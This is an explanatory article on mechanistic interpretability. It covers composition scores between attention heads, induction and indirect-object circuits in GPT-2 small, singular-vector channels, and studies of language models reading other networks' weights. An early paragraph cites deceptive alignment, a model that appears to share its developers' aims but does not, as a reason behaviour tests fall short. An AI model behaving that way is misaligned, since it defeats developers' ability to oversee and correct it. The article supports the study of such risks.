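# Global methods for tracing information flow through neural network weights

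## What it means to trace information through a network's weights

A neural network multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, its weights, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Tracing information flow through the weights means working out from these numbers which parts of the network can pass signals to which others. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The most ambitious question is whether researchers can tell from the weights which parts inform which others for all possible inputs.

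A global description of a network holds for every input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this goal to reading a network as one would read a computer program. Local methods explain one input at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal signals that led a language model to a particular output. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path in the graph led from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another led from Jordan's name to basketball. A different sentence about Jordan would need a new graph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish these single-query accounts from task-level ones, which cover a dataset of similar prompts but still depend on the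 prompts in it.

Safety researchers want claims that hold for every input because behavioural tests cover only a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) adds that a model's ability to learn from its prompt makes its behaviour harder to predict after a long text. A correct and complete description of the weights would also cover the untested inputs, though completeness is hard to achieve.

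### Reading weights in vision models

Researchers used this approach on image classifiers before applying it to language models. The Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, examined one such classifier, InceptionV1. One of the articles, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. It also points out that neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons connect to which and would greatly value knowing the strengths of those connections, which are already available to researchers who study artificial networks.

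They met three obstacles. First, a weight means little until one knows what the units at its two ends respond to, so they labelled each unit with a synthetic image that excites it strongly. (The weights into one car detector, for example, turned out to make it respond to windows above wheels.) Second, units that matter to each other often lie several layers apart, so they multiplied the weight matrices of successive layers, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between, and called the products "expanded weights". Third, there were far too many weights to inspect, so they looked mostly at the largest and admitted that they did not know how much the many small ones mattered.

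Voss and colleagues also found a case where the products are misleading. Some InceptionV1 units detect a transition from fine to coarse texture, and a boundary detector in the next layer responds to the transition in either direction. Units that respond to fine texture both excite and inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the image. These two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the units appear unconnected to the boundary detector.

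### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs.

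*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that we can study each earlier part's contribution to a later layer separately, because the later layer begins by multiplying the sum of those contributions by its input weights. Multiplying the earlier part's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the direct linear connection between them, called a virtual weight, however many layers lie in between. For example, if one unit writes along the direction (1, 0) and another reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight between them is 0.6.

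Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the units that move information between token positions. A head has four weight matrices and works as follows:

1. It multiplies the stream at each position by W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including the current one, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one. To "attend" to a position is to give it a large proportion.
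3. It adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

The four matrices affect what the head does only through two products. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines the score between any two stream vectors and hence where the head attends. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head moves once it attends there. To illustrate this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model once to record where every head attends, then running it again with those attention patterns held fixed. In the second run, the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, are a linear function of the input tokens. We can therefore read from the weights what a head would move, but not whether it attends to a given position in a given text, because that depends on the other tokens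 present.

The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. At each position separately, it multiplies the stream by one weight matrix to produce a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The nonlinear function prevents the two matrices from being multiplied together, so one can follow a linear path into or out of an MLP but not through it. This is a serious gap because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. Many transformers also normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains.

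"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reads rules directly from the weights in the simplest case, a one-layer model without MLPs. It multiplies the matrices from input tokens to output tokens, which gives tables of rules of the form "if this token came earlier and that one is current, raise the score of a third". The tables also reveal the cause of some errors that are hard to explain from the model's behavior alone. For example, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK and OV matrices cannot represent the three-way combination. This follows from the weights, without any test sentences. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such OV table has some 2.5 billion entries, so a global description can be correct and still be far too large for a person to take in.

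### How one head can affect another

With two or more layers, a head can read the output of earlier heads through any of its three inputs. If the earlier output alters the later head's queries, it changes what that head looks for (Q-composition). If it alters the keys, it changes which positions match (K-composition). If it alters the values, it changes what the head moves from those positions (V-composition).

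Q- and K-composition both affect the attention pattern. V-composition combines two movements of information into one, and Elhage and colleagues call the pair of heads a "virtual attention head", with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. For example, the pair could fetch the subject of the previous clause. Each form of composition has a composition score, which is the size of a matrix product, suitably scaled. The product is the later head's QK matrix times the earlier head's OV matrix for K-composition, and the product of the two heads' OV matrices for V-composition.

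A norm measures the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so for the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (3, 0), it is 5. This matrix maps the second input axis to the first output axis with strength 4, and the first input axis to the second output axis with strength 3. Any matrix can be split in this way into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and each pair has a strength, called its singular value. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm (here 16 + 9 = 25), so the norm measures total strength but not direction. A head's QK and OV matrices have few such pairs because its queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands.

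Whole heads and single neurons are often poor units for an explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions or units that each represent one interpretable property. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the word "digital". Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the property.

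In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, have a cosine of −0.5 between each pair, so a unit that reads along one of them also picks up minus half of each of the others. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which creates considerable pressure to share space. Some of the resulting virtual weights, called interference weights, are useless or harmful by-products of this overlap.

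### Two circuits that serve as test cases

A circuit is a set of components in the network, and the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. Two circuits are repeatedly used to test whether a method finds real connections.

The induction circuit continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the current token is "Harry". A previous-token head in an early layer has already copied information about the first "Harry" into the residual stream at "Potter". An induction head in a later layer matches a query from the current "Harry" to the key at "Potter", because its keys are computed from what the previous-token head wrote there. It then attends to "Potter" and raises the score of that token as the next one. This dependence of one head's keys on another head's output is called K-composition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*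 (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because the stream at "Potter" and the stream at the second "Harry" initially share no information.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model and tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe other induction heads that copy whole words or concepts. They report that when the token-level heads are removed, models paraphrase text they would otherwise copy verbatim.

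The second test case is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this, and identifies 26 heads in seven classes. The main path through the circuit has three steps.

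Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads, which use the output of previous-token heads, supply the same signal. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) at the last token of the prompt attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the last token, where the name-mover heads form their queries. The name-mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The signal steers their attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary". The signal mainly carries John's position, and the name itself matters less.

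The circuit is a useful test partly because it contains all three forms of composition. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads through their keys, S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate-token and induction heads through their values, and name movers depend on S-inhibition heads through their queries. The individual heads are also known. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

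Wang and colleagues found these connections by path patching rather than by reading weights. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced the activations along one chosen path with those from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the score of "Mary" fell relative to that of "John". The circuit is therefore a largely independent, though imperfect, check on methods that start from the weights. Run alone, it recovers 87 per cent of the full model's average score gap between the two names. However, a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the list of heads is incomplete. If a method reports a connection outside the circuit, that connection may be an error or may be one that path patching missed.

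Even so, Wang and colleagues used the account to predict errors outside the original data. Since the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from under 1 per cent. They conceded that, with enough effort, one could have found such examples without the circuit.

### Three claims in one phrase

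"Information flows from A to B" can mean that a linear path exists from A to B, that the path carries a signal on real inputs, or that the signal changes the network's output, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

One can establish from the weights alone that a path exists by multiplying the matrices along it and checking that the product is nonzero. The product is almost always nonzero, so this test is not very informative. Ameisen and colleagues observe that features which share a residual stream will all have some connection to one another. The size of the connection could distinguish one pair from another, but how meaningful that size is must be determined empirically. The direct product also leaves out what other layers do to the signal on the way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase earlier contributions by reading a component of the stream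 and writing back its negative.

Whether the path carries a signal depends on the data. In an attribution graph, the part of an edge that runs straight through the residual stream equals the virtual weight (the global part) times the source feature's activation on that prompt (the local part). If the source is inactive, nothing passes, however large the weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never activate together on real text. Where the path runs through an attention head, the head must also attend to the position that holds the signal.

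To show that the signal changes the output, one has to intervene, or at least estimate what an intervention would do. Turner and colleagues distinguish between the size of a virtual weight, its effect on the model's predictions, and its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A signal can arrive and be outweighed by other paths, or it can move the prediction the wrong way. A component can also carry the signal even if removing it changes the output little. The three name movers in GPT-2 small carry the name, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them, the score gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over.

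Influence can also exist without a visible linear path, at least when nonlinear units lie in between, as the boundary detectors in InceptionV1 show.

All three kinds of evidence support the induction circuit, though they come from different models. The K-composition in the weights and the attention patterns on repeated text come from the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect on output, using ablation, the removal of components to see what changes. With all induction heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. Because that experiment removed whole heads, it is evidence that the heads matter but only indirect evidence that their link to a previous-token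 head does. The path patching in GPT-2 small tested that link more directly by altering what the induction heads' keys received from earlier heads, and it found two previous-token heads with a significant effect.

In this literature, "information" usually means a vector, or some component of one, that one part of the network adds to the stream and another part reads. It seldom has Claude Shannon's meaning, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Measuring that requires a probability distribution over inputs, which weights do not supply. Wang and colleagues come closer to Shannon's sense when they replace a head's output with its average over many sentences. This removes whatever varies, such as which name appeared, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it was a name, though they do not measure the information in bits. The distinction matters for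 any method that ranks connections by size, because in a network without noise, shrinking a signal a thousandfold loses none of its Shannon information but cuts the norm of the connection by the same factor.

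## Scoring connections between attention heads with matrix norms

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair could affect the later head's queries, keys or values. Path patching all of these routes would take many runs of the model, and the results would hold only for the chosen prompts. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score, which uses only the weights, so researchers could use it to rank the routes before path patching.

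Let W_OV be the OV matrix of the earlier head, let W′_QK and W′_OV be the matrices of the later head, and let ‖A‖ be the Frobenius norm of A. The three composition scores are:

- Q-composition: ‖W′_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)
- K-composition: ‖W′_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)
- V-composition: ‖W′_OV W_OV‖ / (‖W′_OV‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The first two formulas differ only in the transpose. A head scores a query-side stream vector x against a key-side vector y by computing xᵀ W_QK y, so key-side vectors multiply W_QK from the right and query-side vectors multiply it from the left. Because the formulas divide by the norms of both matrices, doubling every entry of either matrix doesn't change the score.

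The score uses the QK and OV products instead of a head's four separate matrices because those matrices can change without affecting the head's behavior. For example, multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse can change the norms of both, but their product stays the same, and so does the score.

### What the score rewards

Singular values make the meaning of the score clearer. Call the earlier head's matrix the writer, W, and the later head's matrix the reader, R. The writer has output directions w_j with strengths σ_j, and the reader has input directions r_i with strengths ρ_i. A signal that leaves along w_j has been multiplied by σ_j. The reader's direction r_i picks up a fraction of it equal to the cosine of the angle θ_ij between the two directions, and multiplies that by ρ_i. The singular vectors on the outer sides of the product are perpendicular to one another,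 so the squared contributions simply add up:

‖RW‖² = Σ_i Σ_j ρ_i² σ_j² cos² θ_ij

Dividing this sum by ‖R‖² ‖W‖² gives the squared score, which is the average of cos² θ_ij over all pairs of directions, weighted by ρ_i² σ_j². A direction ten times as strong as another therefore gets a hundred times the weight.

The score therefore lies between 0 and 1, but it reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. If two heads each have 64 equally strong directions, and the later head reads from exactly the subspace the earlier head writes to, the score is only 1/8 even though the overlap is perfect.

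To see the effect of the unequal weighting, take the writer diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It sends ten times as strongly along the first axis as along the second, and its norm is √101. If the reader is also diag(10, 1), the product is diag(100, 1), with a norm of about 100, and the score is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the reader is diag(1, 10), the product is diag(10, 10), with a norm of about 14.1, and the score is about 0.14.

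Yet both readers receive everything the writer sends, since one could reconstruct the original signal exactly from either product. The low-scoring reader is arguably better, because it delivers both axes at equal strength, while the high-scoring one delivers the second axis at a hundredth of the strength of the first. A third reader, diag(1, 0), removes the second axis entirely and scores 0.995, the highest of the three.

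A high score means the strongest output directions of one head line up with the strongest input directions of another. This is useful to know if the network carries its important signals in the directions with the largest singular values, but training does not require this.

### The chance level

Two unrelated matrices still have a nonzero product, so the score needs a baseline. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is 1/d on average, because the random direction's squared cosines with any d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and the average is the same for every axis. The squared score is a weighted average of such terms, so its expected value for randomly oriented matrices is also 1/d, whatever their singular values. A typical score is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small, where d is 768. The 64-direction heads with perfect overlap score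 0.125, only about three and a half times this baseline.

The spread around this level does depend on the singular values. For two heads with 64 equally strong directions each, thousands of squared cosines average out, so nearly all random pairs score within a few per cent of 0.036. If a single direction dominates each head, the score is close to the cosine of one random angle, and about one random pair in six scores above 0.05. A score of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence of alignment in the first case but not in the second.

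Elhage and colleagues corrected for chance by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. This centres the scores but does not correct for differences in their spread. They also note that most pairs of heads in their model scored much lower than random matrices do. A score below chance means that the later head's strong input directions point away from the earlier head's strong outputs, but signal can still get through. In two dimensions, for example, the chance level is about 0.71, and the reader diag(1, 10) scores far below that even though it receives the whole signal.

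### The result in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer model without MLPs. They found strong K-composition between some second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, but no significant Q- or V-composition. Those second-layer heads were the induction heads, and the first-layer head was the previous-token head, which also attends weakly to the current token and the token two places back. Most other heads showed no substantial composition.

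A norm discards signs, so a head that seeks out earlier copies of the current token could have the same K-composition score as one that avoids them. To tell these apart, Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the path's matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not turn. Positive eigenvalues here suggest that tokens tend to match themselves, and the eigenvalues for the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive. They had selected these heads for their high scores, but argued that this did not make the check circular, because a matrix product with a large norm need not have positive eigenvalues.

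They also tested the apparent lack of V-composition, since many weak virtual attention heads could matter together even if none stood out. With the attention patterns held fixed, they ran the model repeatedly, each time giving the heads only the outputs saved from the run before. The first run excluded every path through a head, and each later run added paths through one more head in series. Paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. This result agrees with the low V-composition scores and is better evidence than the scores alone, because it measures an effect on the model's predictions.

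The published diagram of the scores contained an error. Moving the last factor of a matrix product to the front preserves the product's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and its nonzero eigenvalues. The software applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which can change. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in its top right corner and B's is a 1 in its top left corner, AB is zero but BA has norm 1. For K-composition, the software had in effect measured how much the later head builds its queries from the subspace into which the earlier head moves data. An induction head should build its queries this way, so the diagram emphasized induction heads and suppressed other kinds of composition.

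The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it shows more composition than before. Two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug was therefore part of the reason that only one first-layer head had seemed to matter.

### Noise in larger models

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on pairs of heads that interact in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The scores were noisy, and heads that interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. A working score would show high V-composition between duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9, and high Q-composition between head 7.9 and name mover 9.9. In plots of the scores between 7.9 and other heads, the members of the circuit were hard to pick out. The paper also cites Singh and colleagues (2024) as having found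 the signal extremely noisy in larger models.

The demonstration in *Talking Heads* is brief, relies on looking at plots, and gives no error rate. The published circuit is also incomplete, so some high-scoring heads outside it may be real partners. Even so, comparing heads with other trained heads is a harder and more relevant test than comparing them with random matrices. Trained heads share a residual stream and may have strong directions in common for many reasons, so a pair can score well above random matrices but no higher than is typical for the model. Anyone searching for a circuit needs the true partners to rank above the other heads.

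A real connection may not stand out in the weighted average. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equally strong directions and communicate through one perfectly aligned pair, while the other directions are random. The aligned pair is one of 4,096 terms and raises the expected score only from 0.036 to 0.039. If the shared direction is half as strong as the others in both heads, the rise is less than half a per cent. Unrelated differences between heads could easily hide a rise that small. Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal when they scored a head's singular directions one at a time.

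The scores can also overstate connections. If many heads write strongly along the same direction and a later head reads strongly from it, the later head will score highly with all of them, even if only one sends it information that matters to the behaviour under study.

### Sensitivity to scale

The score also changes with choices that make no difference to the connection itself. Take any invertible matrix M and insert it, followed by its inverse, between the reader and the writer:

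RW = (R M⁻¹)(M W)

The left and right products are equal, so the later head receives exactly the same signal. The numerator of the score is also unchanged, but the denominator now contains the norms of R M⁻¹ and M W, which can be quite different from those of R and W.

In the earlier example, let M be diag(0.1, 1), which shrinks the first axis by a factor of ten. The writer diag(10, 1) becomes the identity, diag(1, 1). The reader diag(10, 1) becomes diag(100, 1), and the reader diag(1, 10) becomes diag(10, 10). Both pairs now score 0.71, so the gap between their original scores of 0.99 and 0.14 came entirely from the choice of units for the two axes.

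If M is a rotation, the norms and the score do not change. This matters because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it without affecting the model's behaviour. In a model without normalisation, one could also stretch the stream by applying M to everything that writes to it and M⁻¹ to everything that reads from it. The model would still give the same output for every input, but its composition scores would change.

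Real transformers do not have quite this freedom, because most of them apply layer normalisation, and a stretched stream would normalise differently. But normalisation introduces difficulties of its own, and Elhage and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Each step has a different effect on the score:

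- Subtracting the mean deletes whatever an earlier head wrote equally to all coordinates. Unless an analyst removes that component from the OV matrix first, it adds to the head's norm although no later layer can read it.
- Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole vector by one number, which cancels out of the score. If other layers have added a great deal to the stream in the meantime, the head's contribution shrinks relative to the total, and the score does not reflect this.
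- The gains stretch each axis by a different factor, so they belong to the reader. If the gains in front of the reader diag(1, 10) are 10 and 1, the effective reader is diag(10, 10), and its score with the writer diag(10, 1) rises from 0.14 to 0.71.

Two people who analyse the same model can therefore get different scores if only one of them merges the gains into the weights or centres the OV matrices.

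The softmax creates a further problem for measuring Q-composition. Adding the same amount to the attention scores of all positions leaves the attention pattern unchanged. If the keys at all positions share a component, anything that an earlier head adds to the query along that component changes every position's score equally, so it has no effect on the pattern but still counts towards the norm of the product. Elhage and colleagues mention the related difficulty that QK weights are not comparable between queries, and they saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

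### A tighter denominator

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator. They pair the singular values of the two matrices in order, from largest to smallest, multiply each pair, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. This is the largest norm the matrices' product could have if the two matrices could be rotated freely. The new score is therefore 1 whenever the matrices' directions match and are in the same order of strength. The two heads with 64 equally strong directions and perfect overlap, which scored 0.125 before, now score 1.

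The table applies both versions to the example. Its last row is the pair in the row above it after the insertion of M.

| Writer | Reader | Product | Composition score | Score with the tighter denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | diag(10, 1) | diag(100, 1) | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| diag(10, 1) | diag(1, 0) | diag(10, 0) | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| diag(10, 1) | diag(1, 10) | diag(10, 10) | 0.140 | 0.141 |
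| diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 10) | diag(10, 10) | 0.707 | 1.000 |

The new denominator barely changes the problem case. The reader diag(1, 10) still scores 0.14 although it receives everything, and the reader that ignores the second axis now gets the maximum score. Inserting M raises the score from 0.14 to 1, an even larger effect than before.

The change also has a drawback, because comparing pairs of heads fairly now requires a separate baseline for each pair. The chance level is about 1/√d for every pair with the original denominator, but depends on the singular values with the tighter one. In 768 dimensions, it is then about 0.036 when one direction dominates each head and 0.29 when each head has 64 equally strong directions. The other way to stop the score depending on strength is to drop the singular values and compare only the subspaces, as the projection kernel does.

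### Can a language model rediscover the analysis?

In November 2026, two papers reported on whether a language model can do this kind of reading from another network's weights alone. Both responded to Takehi and colleagues (2026), who gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them and how to write new ones. Takehi and colleagues called this weight-space programming.

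In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One experiment used three small character-level transformers, trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Latin letters, each with four layers of six heads. Kundu removed the embedding and output matrices, so that nothing showed which character was which, and gave Claude the remaining 7.1 million weights and a Python session. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the network or any layer of it. It had to find the induction heads and previous-token heads and name the training language.

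The prompt did not suggest a method. In all 15 runs, Claude formed the QK and OV products, computed composition scores against random-matrix baselines and used the term "K-composition". Kundu had identified one induction head in each transformer by running the full model on repeated random characters, and Claude's list included it every time. In every run, every listed head had a higher measured induction score than every unlisted head, but on the Python and English models the list also included heads with weak scores. Claude never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first. It answered "English" for all three models.

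This is evidence that one can find induction heads in small transformers from weights alone. It is weaker evidence that the composition score works, because Claude also used eigenvalues and separated token information from positional information, and Kundu did not test the score by itself. The models were also closer in size to the two-layer model, where the score had worked, than to GPT-2 small, where it had not. "Rediscovery" may also be too strong a word, since the method has been public since 2021 and Claude may have learned it in training.

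Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same model without any tools on image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters, and found no sign that it traced signals through the middle layers. After Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, Claude still found the group of outputs that stood for vehicles, but it named them as if they were in the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. Most conditions had only one run, and Ahmed concedes that following so many weights by hand in a single reply may be infeasible for any reader. The two papers differ in architecture, research question and access to code, so comparing them does not show which of these explains the different results.

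## Splitting attention heads into single-direction channels

Two attention heads may communicate through only one or two directions of the residual stream. A composition score for whole heads averages that channel with thousands of other pairs of directions, which may be why the scores were so noisy in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each direction of a head separately.

### How the decomposition works

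The method takes an earlier head and a later head and has three steps:

1. Split the earlier head's OV matrix into a sum of parts, W = σ₀w₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁w₁v₁ᵀ + …, with one part for each singular value. Part k picks up whatever lies along v_k, multiplies it by σ_k and writes the result along w_k. Each part is a rank-one matrix, which means that all its outputs lie on a single line. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them.
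2. Compute the composition score between each part and the whole matrix R of the later head. The strength σ_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves ‖R w_k‖ / ‖R‖.
3. Compare the 64 scores with one another and look for outliers.

The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared scores of its parts, weighted by σ_k². Scoring the parts separately removes this weighting, so a weak output direction can stand out as clearly as a strong one. In the earlier example of two heads that share one perfectly aligned pair of directions, the aligned part scores 0.125, compared with 0.039 for the whole heads. The other 63 parts score within about 0.01 of the chance level of 0.036.

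The later head's singular values still affect the result because R is not split. A channel that enters the later head through one of its weak directions therefore gets a low score, unless that head is split too.

### Channels in the IOI circuit

Merullo and colleagues applied the method to heads that path patching had already linked in GPT-2 small. They number the parts of a head from zero in order of decreasing strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of S-inhibition head 8.6. This part scored 5 standard deviations above the average for its head against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. The highest of 64 normally distributed values is typically between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two dominant parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, in its V-composition with the S-inhibition heads.

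To test whether these parts matter, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Removing the top-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head usually cut the score by 7–14 per cent. The exception was head 7.3, where it had little effect.

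A second experiment kept only one part of each S-inhibition head. Keeping the parts with the highest composition scores reduced the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions preserved nearly half of the effect. Keeping the parts with the largest singular values reduced it to 0.04. The strongest output directions in these heads therefore carried almost none of the signal that the name mover uses, which is a reason to distrust a score that weights directions by their strength.

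### Switching the inhibited name

A rank-one part can write only along a line, so one can vary its output with a single number. Merullo and colleagues replaced head 8.10's output with a multiple of part 8.10.1's output direction. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the subject first.

Moving along the line one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second. This helped or harmed the model depending on which name was the right answer. The intervention bypassed head 8.10's attention, so the head could not have picked up either name's identity from the sentence. The channel therefore carries a position, as Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Adding or subtracting a vector in the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, at the position of one of the names, also changed which name the model avoided. Randomly chosen heads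 and other parts of the same heads did not have these effects.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that interventions of this kind can mislead, because changing activations in a chosen subspace may alter the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues swapped only the contents of the inhibition channel between pairs of minimally different sentences. The swap removed 97.5 per cent of the score gap between the two names and made the model prefer the other name in 35 per cent of cases. These directions, taken from the weights, came fairly close to one that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task, which achieved 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. Makelov and colleagues' baseline achieved −8 and 0 per cent.

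### The laundry-list task

The same channel helps explain a failure on a different task. A prompt in the "laundry list" task names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct.

Merullo and colleagues set the outputs of three inhibition components to many combinations of values and recorded which object received the most attention from head 9.9. With short lists, the three-dimensional space of values divided into neat regions, one for each position in the list. The regions narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to values in the correct object's region raised accuracy on lists of three from 64 to 86 per cent. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51 per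 cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four.

This intervention shows that the channel can direct attention to a particular item in a list, and that the model doesn't use the channel's full range on its own. It isn't a usable repair, because the experimenters had to know the position of the right answer to choose the region. The limited gain on long lists is consistent with the channel having too little capacity for them. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also did worse on longer lists, but whether they rely on the same mechanism is unknown.

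### No comparable channel for key composition

The search failed on the best-known connection, in which previous-token head 4.11 supplies the keys of induction head 5.5. None of head 4.11's parts stood out.

One plausible explanation is that this connection needs many directions. An induction head has to match whatever token came before, so the previous-token head must pass on enough information to tell thousands of tokens apart. An inhibition signal only has to distinguish a first name from a second, and one direction is enough for that. If so, the connection exists but has no outlier because its signal is spread over many directions. The two kinds of score would then be useful in different cases, since a score for the whole matrix picks up broad overlap, as it did for the induction heads of the two-layer model.

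### How much the search knew in advance

Merullo and colleagues list their reliance on earlier knowledge of GPT-2 small as a limitation. They knew from path patching which heads interact, whether the signal enters through the queries, keys or values, and which behaviour to test.

They also tried to recover the circuit from the weights alone. They started from part 7.9.6, a known inhibition channel, and scored it against the heads before and after it. Most of the IOI circuit stood out in these scores, though it had not in the scores for whole heads. However, they took the starting point from the published circuit and judged by eye that the circuit's members stood out. They set no threshold that would have let someone who did not already know the circuit select the same heads.

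A search for new inputs to head 9.9 found channels with strong connections to it in four heads that had no known role in its attention: 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. The strongest was channel 8.3.0. Investigating this channel's function required running the model on ordinary text, where head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. For example, it attended to an earlier "pork" after "I am eating" but not after "I am drinking". Removing 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Adding a large multiple of its output direction shifted head 9.9's attention slightly on average, but inconsistently across texts. The connection's purpose remained unclear after these experiments.

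Someone studying an unknown model would have no part like 7.9.6 to start from. A full search of GPT-2 small would produce about 1.8 million scores, from 9,504 pairs of heads with three routes per pair and 64 parts per route. Judging the outliers would require knowing what fraction of them carry a useful signal, and a handful of successes among heads with already known roles is not enough to estimate that. The method is therefore better established for finding the directions within a known connection than for finding the connections.

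### Singular vector tracing

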